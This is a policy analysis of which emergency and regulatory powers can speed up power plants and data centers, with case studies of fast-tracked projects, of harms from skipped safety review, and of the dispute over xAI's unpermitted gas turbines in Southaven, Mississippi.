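The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only power in this section aimed at supply delay. Under Title I, the president can require a manufacturer to accept an order needed for national defense and to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The law defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production. It also protects the manufacturer from claims for damages if a priority order makes it deliver late to other customers, so the act is one of the few federal powers that can override the schedule in a private contract.

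A priority order doesn't increase output. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and already has a long line of customers. If the president gives priority to 50 transformers for data centers, those orders take up six months of production, and the other customers wait six months longer. Some of the delayed transformers may be for power plants that would have supplied the same data centers.

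Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government make loans and purchases that can help manufacturers expand and increase output. President Biden made transformers eligible for this support in 2022. The effect of such a program depends on how much money Congress provides.

Neither title clearly suspends environmental review. Trump's emergency order told agencies to send him recommendations if they thought they needed the act, but did not invoke it. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them, though renewal is usually uncontroversial. A company can challenge an order in court, but judges generally defer to the president on what national defense requires.

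### Exemptions for air pollution and endangered species

The president can exempt a plant from federal limits on toxic air pollutants, such as mercury, for up to two years at a time. The Clean Air Act allows this only if the technology needed to meet the limit is unavailable and the exemption is in the interest of national security. In April 2025 Trump used this power to give dozens of coal plants two more years to meet a stricter standard. Environmental groups sued, arguing that plants were already using the technology he had called unavailable.

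This power does not apply to ordinary air permits, so Chevron would still need its permit from Texas for Project Kilby. Most of the pollution in the project's application, including nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, is not on the list of toxic pollutants that an exemption can cover.

The Clean Air Act has a separate provision for energy emergencies. If the president finds, at a governor's request, that a national or regional emergency exists, the governor can suspend parts of the state's air pollution plan for up to four months. The state must first hold a public hearing, and the emergency has to involve high unemployment or the loss of energy supplies that homes need.

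Exemptions under the Endangered Species Act can last much longer. The act bans federal agencies from approving a project that is likely to threaten the survival of a protected species. A committee of senior federal officials, with members from the affected states, can allow the project anyway, but only if it finds that there is no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species. An exemption is normally permanent, but it covers only the duties in the part of the act that contains this ban, and opponents can challenge it in an appeals court.

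The committee had granted only two exemptions before 2025. Trump's emergency order required it to meet at least every three months and set a target of 160 days for resolving an application, including 20 for an initial check. An exemption can come faster if the Defense Secretary finds that national security requires one, because the committee must then grant it.

### The border law that waives almost everything

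Section 102(c) of a 1996 immigration law, amended in 2005, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that would slow the building of barriers and roads at the border. The Secretary alone decides which laws to waive, and the waiver takes effect when the government publishes it. The president does not have to declare an emergency, and the waiver has no expiry date. In 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff used this power to set aside more than 30 laws, including NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, along with state and local rules on the same subjects.

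The law also limits challenges in court. Opponents can argue only that a waiver violates the Constitution, and they have 60 days to sue. If they lose in the trial court, they can't go to an appeals court and can only ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which it has declined to do.

Even with this power, the government has to pay for private land, and it has had to bring separate court cases to take land from unwilling owners in Texas. It also needs money from Congress. The waiver does not make steel, concrete or crews arrive any sooner.

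Congress could pass a similar law for data centers or power plants, and nothing in the Constitution would obviously stop it from overriding NEPA or state permits. But a president can't do the same by declaring more emergencies. The Michigan ruling suggests that courts will resist attempts to use a narrower power so broadly.

### Data centers on federal land

Trump's order on data centers, Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, relies on ordinary powers rather than emergency ones. The projects it covers include those that would add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million, as well as the power plants and lines that serve them. The order tells agencies to look for existing categorical exclusions that fit these projects and to propose new ones. It also directs the departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense to offer suitable federal land. It does not suspend any law, and agencies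 have to follow the usual procedures to adopt new rules.

Building on federal land can avoid some local delays, because cities and counties have little power to zone it. But a private company needs a lease or other approval from a federal agency, which normally triggers NEPA review. The developer might have avoided that review by building on private land.

State environmental law mostly still applies on federal land. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that California could require a company mining in a national forest to get a state environmental permit. A gas plant beside a data center on federal land would also need a state air permit. The Interior Department's 14-day procedure might shorten the plant's federal review, but it would not shorten the state permitting process.

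Special compute zones would combine several of these powers in one place. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress proposed them in Rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* as areas where companies could quickly build AI computing clusters of at least 5 GW. The government would choose sites with existing power infrastructure or good solar or geothermal resources, and give priority to turbine and transformer orders for the zones. In return, AI companies would have to protect their systems against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

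The proposal has a stronger legal basis for giving equipment priority than for its other measures. Its exemption from endangered species rules would need a finding from the Defense Secretary. Its emergency exception from NEPA relied on the CEQ rule that no longer exists, so each agency would have to use its own procedure and meet its own conditions. The proposal also relies on a clause in the Defense Production Act to waive NEPA. The clause lets the government make some purchases "without regard" to existing legal limits, but it covers the terms on which the government buys and sells, and a court might well refuse to extend it to environmental review.

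Fist wanted new exclusions so that federal loans could pay for early work, such as design, without a full review. That part of his plan has since become easier, because under the December 2026 law a federal loan generally no longer triggers NEPA by itself.

A zone created by the president would mainly coordinate existing powers. It would not suspend state law, whereas some special economic zones abroad do suspend national rules. The same limit applies to the industrial parks that Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, reportedly plans to build on federal land with Japanese money. Gizmodo's *Softbank CEO Wants to Build ‘Trump Industrial Parks’ on Federal Land* compares the plan to the "freedom cities" that Trump proposed in 2023. The federal government would provide the land for either idea, but exemptions from state permits would need an act of Congress or the state's consent.

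States can create their own zones, and some have considered doing so for data centers. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that such zones mainly give companies tax breaks, while offering residents little accountability and few benefits. That criticism applies less to Fist's proposal, which focuses on permits, equipment and loans, though the proposal would also give people near a 5 GW site less time to object.

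### Emergency powers in California and the European Union

Governors can often suspend more law than the president can, but only the law of their own state. California law lets a governor suspend state regulatory statutes during a declared emergency if following them would hinder the response. After fires destroyed thousands of buildings around Los Angeles in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom used this power to suspend the state's environmental review law and coastal permit rules for people rebuilding. Replacement buildings could be up to 10% larger than the old ones. The state legislature can end an emergency by a resolution that the governor can't veto, but Congress has no such check on the president.

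Newsom's order didn't affect federal law, and owners still needed building permits from their city or county. Its size limit also meant the order couldn't be used for projects unrelated to the fires. Texas governors have a similar power in a declared disaster. They couldn't use this power to exempt a large gas plant like Kilby from an air permit, because the federal Clean Air Act requires the permit even though a Texas agency issues it.

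In December 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies, EU governments adopted an emergency regulation that set binding permit deadlines for renewable energy projects in all member states. Authorities had three months to decide on solar panels on buildings and six months to decide on upgrades to existing renewable plants. Countries could also exempt projects from individual environmental assessment in areas they had already assessed as a whole.

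The regulation presumed that renewable energy projects served an overriding public interest, which made them easier to approve even if they would harm protected wildlife. Opponents could still go to court, but the presumption weakened their case. The regulation was meant to last 18 months, but governments extended parts of it until June 2025. Its main ideas continued in the Renewable Energy Directive. Unlike Trump's energy emergency, the regulation covered wind and solar power.

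### Which delays can each power remove?

None of these powers shortens the physical work of building, and only the Defense Production Act shortens the wait for equipment.

| Power | National reviews and permits | State and local permits | Wait for equipment | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declaration alone | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Executive Order 14318 | Encourages shorter reviews for data centers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
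| Interior's emergency reviews | Cuts studies to 14 or 28 days | No effect | No effect | Still possible |
| Section 202(c) | Can override environmental limits for up to 90 days at a time | Can override environmental limits, not zoning | No effect | Owner not liable for obeying; order still open to challenge |
| Defense Production Act | No clear power to waive them | No effect | Moves chosen buyers forward; loans can expand factories | Protects suppliers that deliver late to others |
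| Clean Air Act exemption | Suspends toxic pollutant limits for up to two years at a time | Ordinary air permits remain | No effect | Still possible |
| Endangered Species Act committee | Removes one obstacle to approval | No effect | No effect | Still possible |
| Border law, section 102(c) | Can waive all of them, for barriers and roads only | Can waive them too | No effect | Constitutional claims only |
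| California governor's emergency power | No effect | Can suspend state procedures | No effect | Removes claims under suspended laws |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Set deadlines and allowed some exemptions | Same deadlines applied | No effect | Still possible, but harder to win |

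## How much faster did projects go when rules were suspended?

When governments suspend rules, projects usually get approved much sooner but often aren't finished sooner. A gas terminal in Germany and a highway in Philadelphia opened much sooner than usual because both had a usable site and needed little new construction. German wind farms, the US border wall and a uranium mine in Utah also got faster approvals, but then had to wait for land, money, grid connections or further permits.

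| Project | Usual time | Time with rules suspended | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven, 2022 | Probably five years or more | About 10 months | An existing jetty and a chartered ship |
| Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, 2023 | Months, by early estimates | 12 days for a temporary road, under a year for the permanent repair | Emergency money and round-the-clock crews |
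| German onshore wind, since 2022 | 26 months for a permit, then 28 to start running (2023) | 17 months for a permit, then 31 to start running (early 2026) | More land and higher prices |
| US border wall, 2017–2021 | No comparable wall without waivers | About 458 miles in four years, mostly replacing old barriers | Federal land along much of the route |
| Velvet-Wood uranium mine, 2025 | Up to a year for the federal review | 14 days or less for the review, but no ore by August 2026 | An old mine that needed little new land |

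### The Wilhelmshaven gas terminal

Before 2022 Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Plans for one at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, dated to at least 2017, but regulation, political opposition and cheap Russian gas had held them up. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government decided to go ahead. Crews started work on May 5 and finished the berth in 194 days. Chancellor Olaf Scholz opened the terminal on December 17, and DW's *Germany* (2022) put the whole project at just under 10 months.

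The Maritime Executive reported that authorities granted an "early start," which let crews begin before the full permit arrived. A special act also allowed the project to go ahead without an environmental impact assessment. The act took effect on June 1, almost four weeks after work began, so it can't explain the early start.

The project built in those 194 days was also fairly small. Crews added a docking platform and mooring points to an existing cargo facility, according to LNG Prime's *Germany’s first LNG jetty completed in Wilhelmshaven*. The National's *Germany ready for winter with 'speedy' new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022) reports that the job took 30 to 40 engineers a day and 3,000 cubic meters of concrete. The machinery that turns the liquid back into gas arrived on a chartered ship built in 2018. Olaf Lies, a minister in the state government, credited the speed to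 the existing port and the early choice of site, according to IENE's *Germany Inaugurates First New LNG Terminal*.

A second terminal in the same town helps separate the effect of the rules from that of the site. The special act covered it too, but it needed a new jetty about 1.5 km offshore, in what LNG Industry describes as one of Europe's strongest currents. Planning, approval and construction took two and a half years, which COMPRESSORtech2's *Germany brings third floating LNG terminal online* calls less than half the usual time for large projects of this kind. On these figures, emergency treatment cut the time from at least 60 months to 30, and the first terminal's easier site and greater urgency cut it by about another 20 months. The estimate is rough, partly because the usual time may include onshore terminals with large storage tanks, which take longer to build than a jetty.

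### Twelve days to reopen Interstate 95

In June 2023 a tanker truck crashed and burned under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and part of the highway collapsed. Early estimates were that the highway would stay closed for months, according to Axios' *I-95 reopens nearly two weeks after deadly collapse* (2023). Six lanes reopened after 12 days.

In those 12 days, crews filled the gap beneath the road and paved over it rather than rebuilding the bridge, as AASHTO Journal's *PennDOT Celebrates Permanent Fixes to I-95 Damage* explains. The permanent repair took most of a year. Comparing 12 days with the usual time for a new bridge therefore exaggerates the time saved, although drivers could use the highway again.

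Governor Josh Shapiro's disaster proclamation released $7 million of state money. The federal government added $3 million, and President Biden promised to reimburse the state in full for the first part of the work, according to Billy Penn (2024). In Pennsylvania, a disaster proclamation also lets agencies skip normal bidding. Crews worked around the clock. Shapiro said that project managers could make decisions without going through the usual bureaucracy and that the rebuilding plan was ready when demolition ended, according to a summary in MONTCO Today's *How Pennsylvania Rebuilt I-95 in 12 Days and What We Learned* (2023).

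Repairing an existing road rarely requires a long environmental review, so the suspended rules mostly concerned contracts and spending. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much time waiving the review for a new power plant would save. But other builders could copy the project's practice of preparing the design while another crew clears the site, which requires no waiver.

### German wind: five times the permits, twice the turbines

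When Scholz opened the Wilhelmshaven terminal, he called its pace "the new German speed" for infrastructure (Clean Energy Wire, *Speedy LNG terminal opening should set pace for infrastructure modernisation*). Onshore wind is a good test of that claim because the government prioritized a whole industry rather than one project. In 2022 it declared renewable energy to be in the "overriding public interest," a status the EU's emergency regulation also used.

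| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New permits, GW | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 14.1 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| New turbines running, GW | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Average months to get a permit | 22 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 17 | 17 |
| Average months from permit to operation | 26 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 31 |

The figures up to 2025 come from Quentin's *Status of Onshore Wind Energy Development in Germany in the Year 2025* (2026), which he compiled for Germany's wind and solar agency. The 2026 figures come from his update, *Status des Windenergieausbaus an Land in Deutschland im 1. Halbjahr 2026* (2026).

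The public-interest rule accounts for only part of the increase in permits. Solarserver's *Windenergie* (2026) also lists new deadlines for authorities and a law that sets aside an average of 2% of the country's land for wind. The financial terms improved too. Wind developers compete in government auctions for a guaranteed price, and the maximum bid rose by 25% in 2023.

Between 2022 and 2025, the capacity permitted each year grew almost fivefold, while the capacity starting operation each year only doubled. This comparison is slightly misleading because a turbine takes more than two years to go from permit to operation. Most of the 5.2 GW that opened in 2025 got permits in about 2023, when authorities approved 7.6 GW.

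A fairer test is to add the wait for a permit to the wait between permit and operation for the same turbines. Turbines that opened in early 2026 had typically received their permits in late 2023, when a permit took about 26 months. They took another 31 months to start running, for a total of roughly 57 months. Turbines that opened in 2022, before the reforms, took about 50. The newer turbines took longer because most of them got their permits before permitting sped up. If permits keep taking 17 months and the later steps 31, the total will fall to about 48 months, close to the 2022 figure.

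Institutional delays also account for much of the 31 months. After getting a permit, developers wait an average of six months to win an auction. About 35% of the turbines that opened in early 2026 had their permits changed, often to allow a larger or different model, and approval took seven months on average. Quentin also lists lawsuits, problems with grid connections and, increasingly, permits to move oversized parts by road. Between 2011 and 2017, the time from permit to operation was typically just under a year. Turbines have roughly doubled in power since 2016, but the fastest projects in early 2026 still took only about 13 months, so the physical work probably takes about a year or less.

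The auctions now hold back many projects that already have permits. The government offered 10.96 GW in 2026, down from 14.43 GW in 2025, according to IWR's *Windenergie an Land* (2026). Fachagentur Wind und Solar's *Ausbaustatus der Windenergie an Land im 1. Halbjahr 2026* (2026) calculated in July that 14.2 GW of wind projects with permits would win no award that year. In the state of Brandenburg, the local industry association partly blamed missing grid connections for a 43% fall in new installations in the first half of 2026, when the capacity receiving permits nearly doubled, as Solarserver's *Windenergie-Ausbau wächst* (2026) reports.

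Installations may still catch up with permits. Of the permitted turbines not yet running in mid-2026, 63% had received their permits within the previous 18 months, so many were still going through the normal steps. But from January to October 2026, Germany installed only about 9% more onshore wind capacity than in the same months of 2025.

### The border wall after the waivers

The U.S. border wall comes closest to showing which delays remain when permits take no time, because one official can waive every law that would slow its construction. The first Trump administration had built about 458 miles of barriers by January 2021, most of which replaced older ones.

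Progress on the border barriers depended heavily on who owned the land. In California, Arizona and New Mexico, the federal government has reserved a 60-foot strip along much of the border since 1907, so crews could start there without the government having to buy land. Most of the border land in Texas is private. By July 2020, according to the Government Accountability Office, the government had acquired 135 private tracts for barriers and was still working to acquire another 991. The government could waive laws in all four states, so the waiver power doesn't explain why building was easier in some places than in others.

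Time in court is a poor measure of this delay, because the government can take ownership at the start of a case and argue about the price afterwards. Some Texas land cases that began in 2008 were still open a decade later. Before taking ownership, the government has to survey the land, find the owners and usually try to negotiate with them.

Money and politics also affected how fast the border wall was built. In early 2019 Congress provided about $1.4 billion for barriers, though Trump had asked for $5.7 billion. He declared an emergency to move military funds to the project, which led to lawsuits. Biden then paused construction on his first day in office, while contracts were still under way. Nobody has built a comparable American wall without waivers, so there is no way to calculate how many months the waivers saved.

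### Is the Velvet-Wood mine producing?

Anfield Energy, the mine's owner, filed its plan with Utah and the Bureau of Land Management in May 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Utah uranium project fast-tracked under US emergency procedures*. The Interior Department approved the plan in May 2025 under the 14-day procedure. The company received its final state construction permit that autumn and broke ground on November 6, according to World Nuclear News' *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine*. It also needed a federal explosives permit, which it announced in July 2026 (Anfield Energy, 2026).

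By the end of August 2026, 15 months after the federal approval, Anfield had carried out its first underground blast but had not announced any ore production, according to *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades* (Lacostales, 2026). It still had to finish a water treatment plant, test it for 60 days and then pump out the flooded workings. It expected the pumping to take two to three months, so if the tests began in mid-September, the pumping would end in January or February 2027. In July Anfield was still promising production by the end of 2026, which it might achieve by mining newly blasted sections first.

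The emergency procedure cut the federal review by up to 50 weeks, but it probably saved the project less time than that. If an ordinary assessment had started in May 2025 and taken the full year that the law allows, construction could have started in May 2026, about six months later than it did. The project lost the other five months or so of the saving because Anfield still had to wait for its state permit. If the bureau had begun an ordinary assessment soon after the plan arrived in 2024, construction might have started just as early without the emergency procedure.

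Even the six months may not bring any uranium to market sooner. Unless another mill takes the ore, it must wait for Anfield's Shootaring Canyon mill, which has been idle for more than four decades. The company was aiming to restart the mill in 2027 and still needed to renew its license, according to Investing News Network's *Anfield Energy Preps Shootaring Mill for 2027 Uranium Revival* (2026). Tomesco (2026) reported in *SW US* that in August the company also planned to raise at least $50 million for the work.

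### Why the fastest cases are a poor guide

The terminal and the highway had a site, funding and a simple design when their governments lifted the rules, so approvals and contracts were among the few remaining obstacles. Velvet-Wood also reused an old site, but the mine was flooded and the mill needed rebuilding. A waiver saves the most time when the physical work is short and everything else is ready, which is unusual for a large new power plant.

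Governments also choose which projects to hurry. Anfield's chief executive, Corey Dias, thought Velvet-Wood suited a fast review because it was a former mine with a small environmental footprint. It would disturb only three new acres, according to World Nuclear News' *Fast-tracked US uranium project receives federal approval*. A new gas plant or a long transmission line has more effects to study, so a 14-day review would either leave more out or need far more staff. The five cases are well known because they were unusually fast or controversial, so they can't show how often suspending rules works.

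### Why priority does not scale

Giving one construction project priority speeds it up partly by delaying others, as a priority order for transformers does. As an invented example, suppose a region has three road crews and three identical repairs, each of which would take one crew three months. If each crew takes one repair, all three finish in month 3. If the crews work in shifts on one repair at a time, and lose no time by sharing the site, the repairs finish in months 1, 2 and 3. The first repair then takes a third of the time and the average finish date is a month earlier, but the region still completes only three repairs in three months.

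Relaxing rules scales better than giving projects priority, because one project's permit doesn't use up another's. German authorities approved almost five times as much wind capacity in 2025 as in 2022 while taking less time over each permit. Ships, crews and grid capacity are limited, so giving one project priority leaves less for others. Only a few dozen floating gas terminals existed in 2022, and each one Germany chartered was unavailable to other countries.

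The wind figures are therefore more useful than the 194 days at Wilhelmshaven for forecasting a whole economy. A fall from 57 months to 48 would shorten the average project by about a sixth, even though permitting would be about a third faster. The gain could grow if Germany enlarges its auctions and grid companies add connections, or disappear if projects continue to get permits faster than the auctions or the grid can absorb them.

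## What has it cost to skip safety and environmental review?

The worst losses came when builders skipped a specific precaution against a danger that engineers already understood. The evidence that skipping a general environmental review causes disasters is weaker, because such a review often doesn't examine the part that later fails. The people harmed were usually not the ones who had saved time.

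| Case | Missing safeguard | Harm | Who bore most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks Nest tunnel, West Virginia, 1930–31 | Wet drilling, ventilation and masks against silica dust | An estimated 764 deaths | Tunnel workers, most of them Black migrants |
| Hanford plutonium works, Washington State, from 1943 | Lasting treatment and storage of radioactive waste | 56 million gallons of waste in tanks; $364–589 billion still to spend on the site (2025 estimate) | Taxpayers, workers, nearby residents and tribes |
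| Türkiye's building amnesty of 2018 | Enforcement of building rules | More than 50,000 deaths in Türkiye in the 2023 earthquakes, from all causes | People living in weak buildings |
| Wenzhou rail collision, China, 2011 | Proper review of new signaling equipment | 40 deaths | Passengers |
| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | Environmental review of the individual well | 11 deaths; about 4.9 million barrels of oil | Rig workers, coastal businesses and BP, which paid over $65 billion |

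### How far did the missing safeguard cause the harm?

At Hawks Nest, skipping dust control caused nearly all of the harm. Crews dug a three-mile tunnel for a hydroelectric plant through rock rich in silica, whose dust scars the lungs. Drilling with water keeps the dust down, but the crews did much of their drilling dry because it was faster. The physician Martin Cherniack's *The Hawk's Nest Incident* (1986) estimates that 764 workers died. The estimate is uncertain because many sick workers left the area before they died. The marker near the site records only 109 admitted deaths. State law gave tunnel workers little protection against dust, so nobody had to waive a rule.

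The link between poor review and the Wenzhou train collision is nearly as direct. After a lightning strike, faulty control equipment showed a section of track as clear when a train had stopped there, and another train ran into it. The Chinese government's investigation found that the Railway Ministry had approved the equipment without a proper technical review. A better review might well have found the flaw, although staff also responded badly after the equipment failed.

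Wartime haste explains only part of the cost of cleaning up Hanford. Builders finished the first large reactor in about a year, and engineers stored its waste in single-walled steel tanks that they considered temporary. But most of the waste came from the decades after the war, and the government kept using those tanks until 1980. The estimate also covers the cleanup of the whole site, including reactors and groundwater.

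In Türkiye, owners could pay a fee to legalize buildings that broke planning or construction rules. An official of the country's city planners' association told the BBC that up to 75,000 buildings in the earthquake zone had received such amnesties. The 2018 amnesty removed a reason to strengthen or demolish those buildings, though any weakness predated it. Earlier amnesties had led builders to expect another. Many buildings with ordinary permits also collapsed, and no public count shows how many of the dead lived in buildings with amnesties.

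Deepwater Horizon is the weakest of the five cases. In 2009 the federal offshore regulator used a categorical exclusion to approve BP's plan for the well without a detailed NEPA review. The blowout followed a failed cement seal, a misread pressure test and a safety valve that did not close the well. A NEPA review would have described the risks to the coast and might have led to a better spill plan, but it would not normally have tested the cement. The regulator had already reviewed drilling across that part of the Gulf and treated a very large spill as unlikely.

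Like the fast projects, these cases are not a fair sample, so they can't show how often haste leads to disaster.

### The gas turbines behind Colossus

The best-documented current dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. xAI says it built this first data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days. It ran gas turbines to supply part of the site's power without a permit, under an exemption for equipment that stays less than a year, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The site had as many as 35 turbines. xAI later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

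For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. On that basis, they needed no air permit. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), xAI installed the turbines between August 1 and December 18. By April 2026 at least 27 were on site, with at least 495 MW of combined capacity.

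The number of turbines then grew quickly. Regulators' emails showed 59 unpermitted turbines in July, about twice as many as xAI had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By October, the lawsuit covered 69 turbines.

Separately, xAI applied for a permit to build a permanent plant with 41 turbines and received it on March 10, 2026. If the company had waited for that permit before installing anything, it would have started at least seven months later, unless it had applied sooner. Waiting for the permanent turbines, which arrived late, would have taken even longer. The state lets trailer-mounted turbines run for up to 12 months, but it allowed some to run for another five because of that delay, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

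The "temporary" turbines sit on trailers, but the business of leasing them looks long-term. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and Liu, 2026) notes that the company leasing out the turbines spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts. One of its contracts with another data center could last 18 years. At the end of July, xAI said that removing all the unpermitted turbines from Southaven would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

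### What the satellites measured

The main difference between the two plants is a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides (NOx) from the exhaust. NOx irritates the lungs and helps form smog. The permit for the permanent turbines is based on them having these catalysts, so it limits the whole plant to 47 kilograms of NOx an hour.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) estimated the temporary turbines' emissions using hourly readings from TEMPO, a satellite instrument that measures pollution over North America in daylight. The researchers aligned the readings by wind direction to separate the turbines' plume from Memphis's background pollution. They estimated that the turbines emitted, on average, about 19 times the permitted rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 26 times. That average is close to 900 kilograms of NOx an hour, compared with 21 at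 a nearby power station run by the Tennessee Valley Authority.

If the turbines kept up that rate all year, they would emit about 8,600 US tons of NOx. This total is uncertain because the satellite measures emissions only by day, and the researchers discarded hours with cloud or very light wind. But the plaintiffs in the lawsuit don't appear to have exaggerated when they estimated a potential of more than 5,000 tons, which is almost exactly the low end of the satellite range.

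Qiang and colleagues instead compared readings around the turbines in 2026 with readings from the same days and hours of the two preceding years. They found a pollution hotspot that crossed the state line, so some of the pollution reached people in Tennessee, whose regulators had no say over the Mississippi permit. Neither study measured illness, and estimating the health damage would require data on how much of the pollution people breathed.

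### The company, the regulators and the neighbors

When critics objected to the Memphis site, xAI said that its turbines would have equipment to reduce emissions. It also cited billions of dollars of investment, millions in local taxes and hundreds of jobs. The company was spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant. In Mississippi, MDEQ maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules. Its spokesperson, Jan Schaefer, said the permanent plant's draft permit had met "all legal and technical requirements," according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026).

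Residents describe noise as well as fumes. Jason Haley, a Southaven resident and member of a local campaign group, called the project "an industrial surge imposed on our residential community." Hundreds of people attended the public hearings on the permanent plant, and HNGN reports that everyone there opposed it. A proposed class action over the noise is before a federal court. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies have asked the judge to dismiss several of the suit's claims.

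The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sees the turbines as an issue of who has to live with pollution. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. The group's lawyers say that people near the first Memphis site already faced four times the national cancer risk. The turbines can't have caused that, since the area had other industry long before xAI arrived, but they add to already heavy pollution.

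### Where the lawsuits stood in December 2026

The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026, asking the court to stop xAI from running the turbines until they had gone through permitting. xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and that the NAACP had no right to sue. In January, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a rule saying that such turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The rule also loosened NOx limits for turbines in temporary use. In June, the Justice Department nevertheless joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the military relied on the company's AI models and that only the government could decide to end or continue such a suit.

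Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request to dismiss the case on October 19, writing that she did not consider its national security concerns relevant. On October 30 she rejected xAI's request too, finding that the turbines, which are large and do not move under their own power while running, were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air pollution plan. MDEQ replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

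The rulings have not stopped the turbines. The NAACP's motion for an immediate halt was still pending after the October 30 decision. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*. The permanent plant is in a stronger legal position. The state's permit board upheld the permit for its 41 turbines after a two-day hearing in November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. xAI has already installed eight converted jet engines under that permit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

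MDEQ has been stricter about water. In July it found that xAI had started construction on about 30 acres without the permits meant to keep mud and chemicals out of streams. Inspectors saw no protection around storm drains at one of the two properties. The state can fine the company $25,000 for each day of violation, and xAI told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million. That is much less than the revenue from one day of operation, which would be about $27 million for half a gigawatt of AI computing at the $20 billion a year per gigawatt assumed earlier.

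### Fast projects that were safe

France's nuclear program and China's high-speed rail network are evidence that construction can be both quick and safe under a working regulator. France connected dozens of reactors to its grid in about 15 years, starting in the late 1970s, and none has had an accident that seriously harmed the public. It built the same few designs repeatedly, so its regulator could apply what it had learned from one reactor to the next. After the Wenzhou collision, China's government lowered train speeds and inspected the rail network, but it kept building. The network has grown to more than 45,000 km without another collision like it.

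Some reviews also take time and prevent nothing, as with the Gulf-wide studies that preceded Deepwater Horizon. NEPA makes such failures more likely because it doesn't require agencies to remove the dangers they describe. In Southaven, most of the benefit of review would come from one enforceable limit in the air permit. A permit issued in a month with the same limit would have protected neighbors from NOx just as well, but it would have given them less time to object to the noise.

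The months a review takes are easy to count, but the accidents it prevents leave no record. A list of reviews that found nothing wrong therefore understates their value. Some builders also prepare more carefully because they expect an inspector, and that benefit doesn't appear in the inspector's findings.

### What harm does delay cause?

Slow approval of clean power also harms people. The SunZia wind power line opened about five years later than its developer had once planned. If the line carries an average of 1.2 GW (40% of its 3 GW capacity) and the wind power replaces gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each year of delay added about 4.2 million tonnes of emissions, and five years added 21 million. At an assumed $100 of climate damage per tonne, the delay cost the world about $2.1 billion. The true figure could be much lower, because the wind farm and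 its customers might not have been ready in 2021 even if the permits had been.

Slow grid connections also contributed to the pollution in Southaven, because they push developers to generate power on site. Qiang and colleagues report that the gas capacity American developers were planning for data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW. Nearly half of the proposed equipment was piston engines or simple-cycle turbines, which pollute more per unit of electricity than combined-cycle plants. A faster grid connection could therefore have reduced air pollution more than a slower permit, if the grid's power was cleaner.

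### When does a waiver pay?

A waiver pays if the value of the time saved exceeds the added probability of harm times its size:

value of the time saved > (chance of harm without review − chance with review) × cost of the harm

As an example with invented figures, suppose skipping a one-year review earns a builder $300 million and brings people nearby $50 million in wages and tax revenue. The review would have cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 5% to 1%. If the accident happens, the builder pays a fifth of the cost and people nearby bear the rest.

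| | Gain from the year saved | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | $300 million | $40 million | +$260 million |
| People nearby | $50 million | $160 million | −$110 million |
| Everyone | $350 million | $200 million | +$150 million |

The waiver passes the test even though it leaves the neighbors worse off. The builder could pay them $110 million and still gain $150 million, but it has no reason to do so unless the law requires it.

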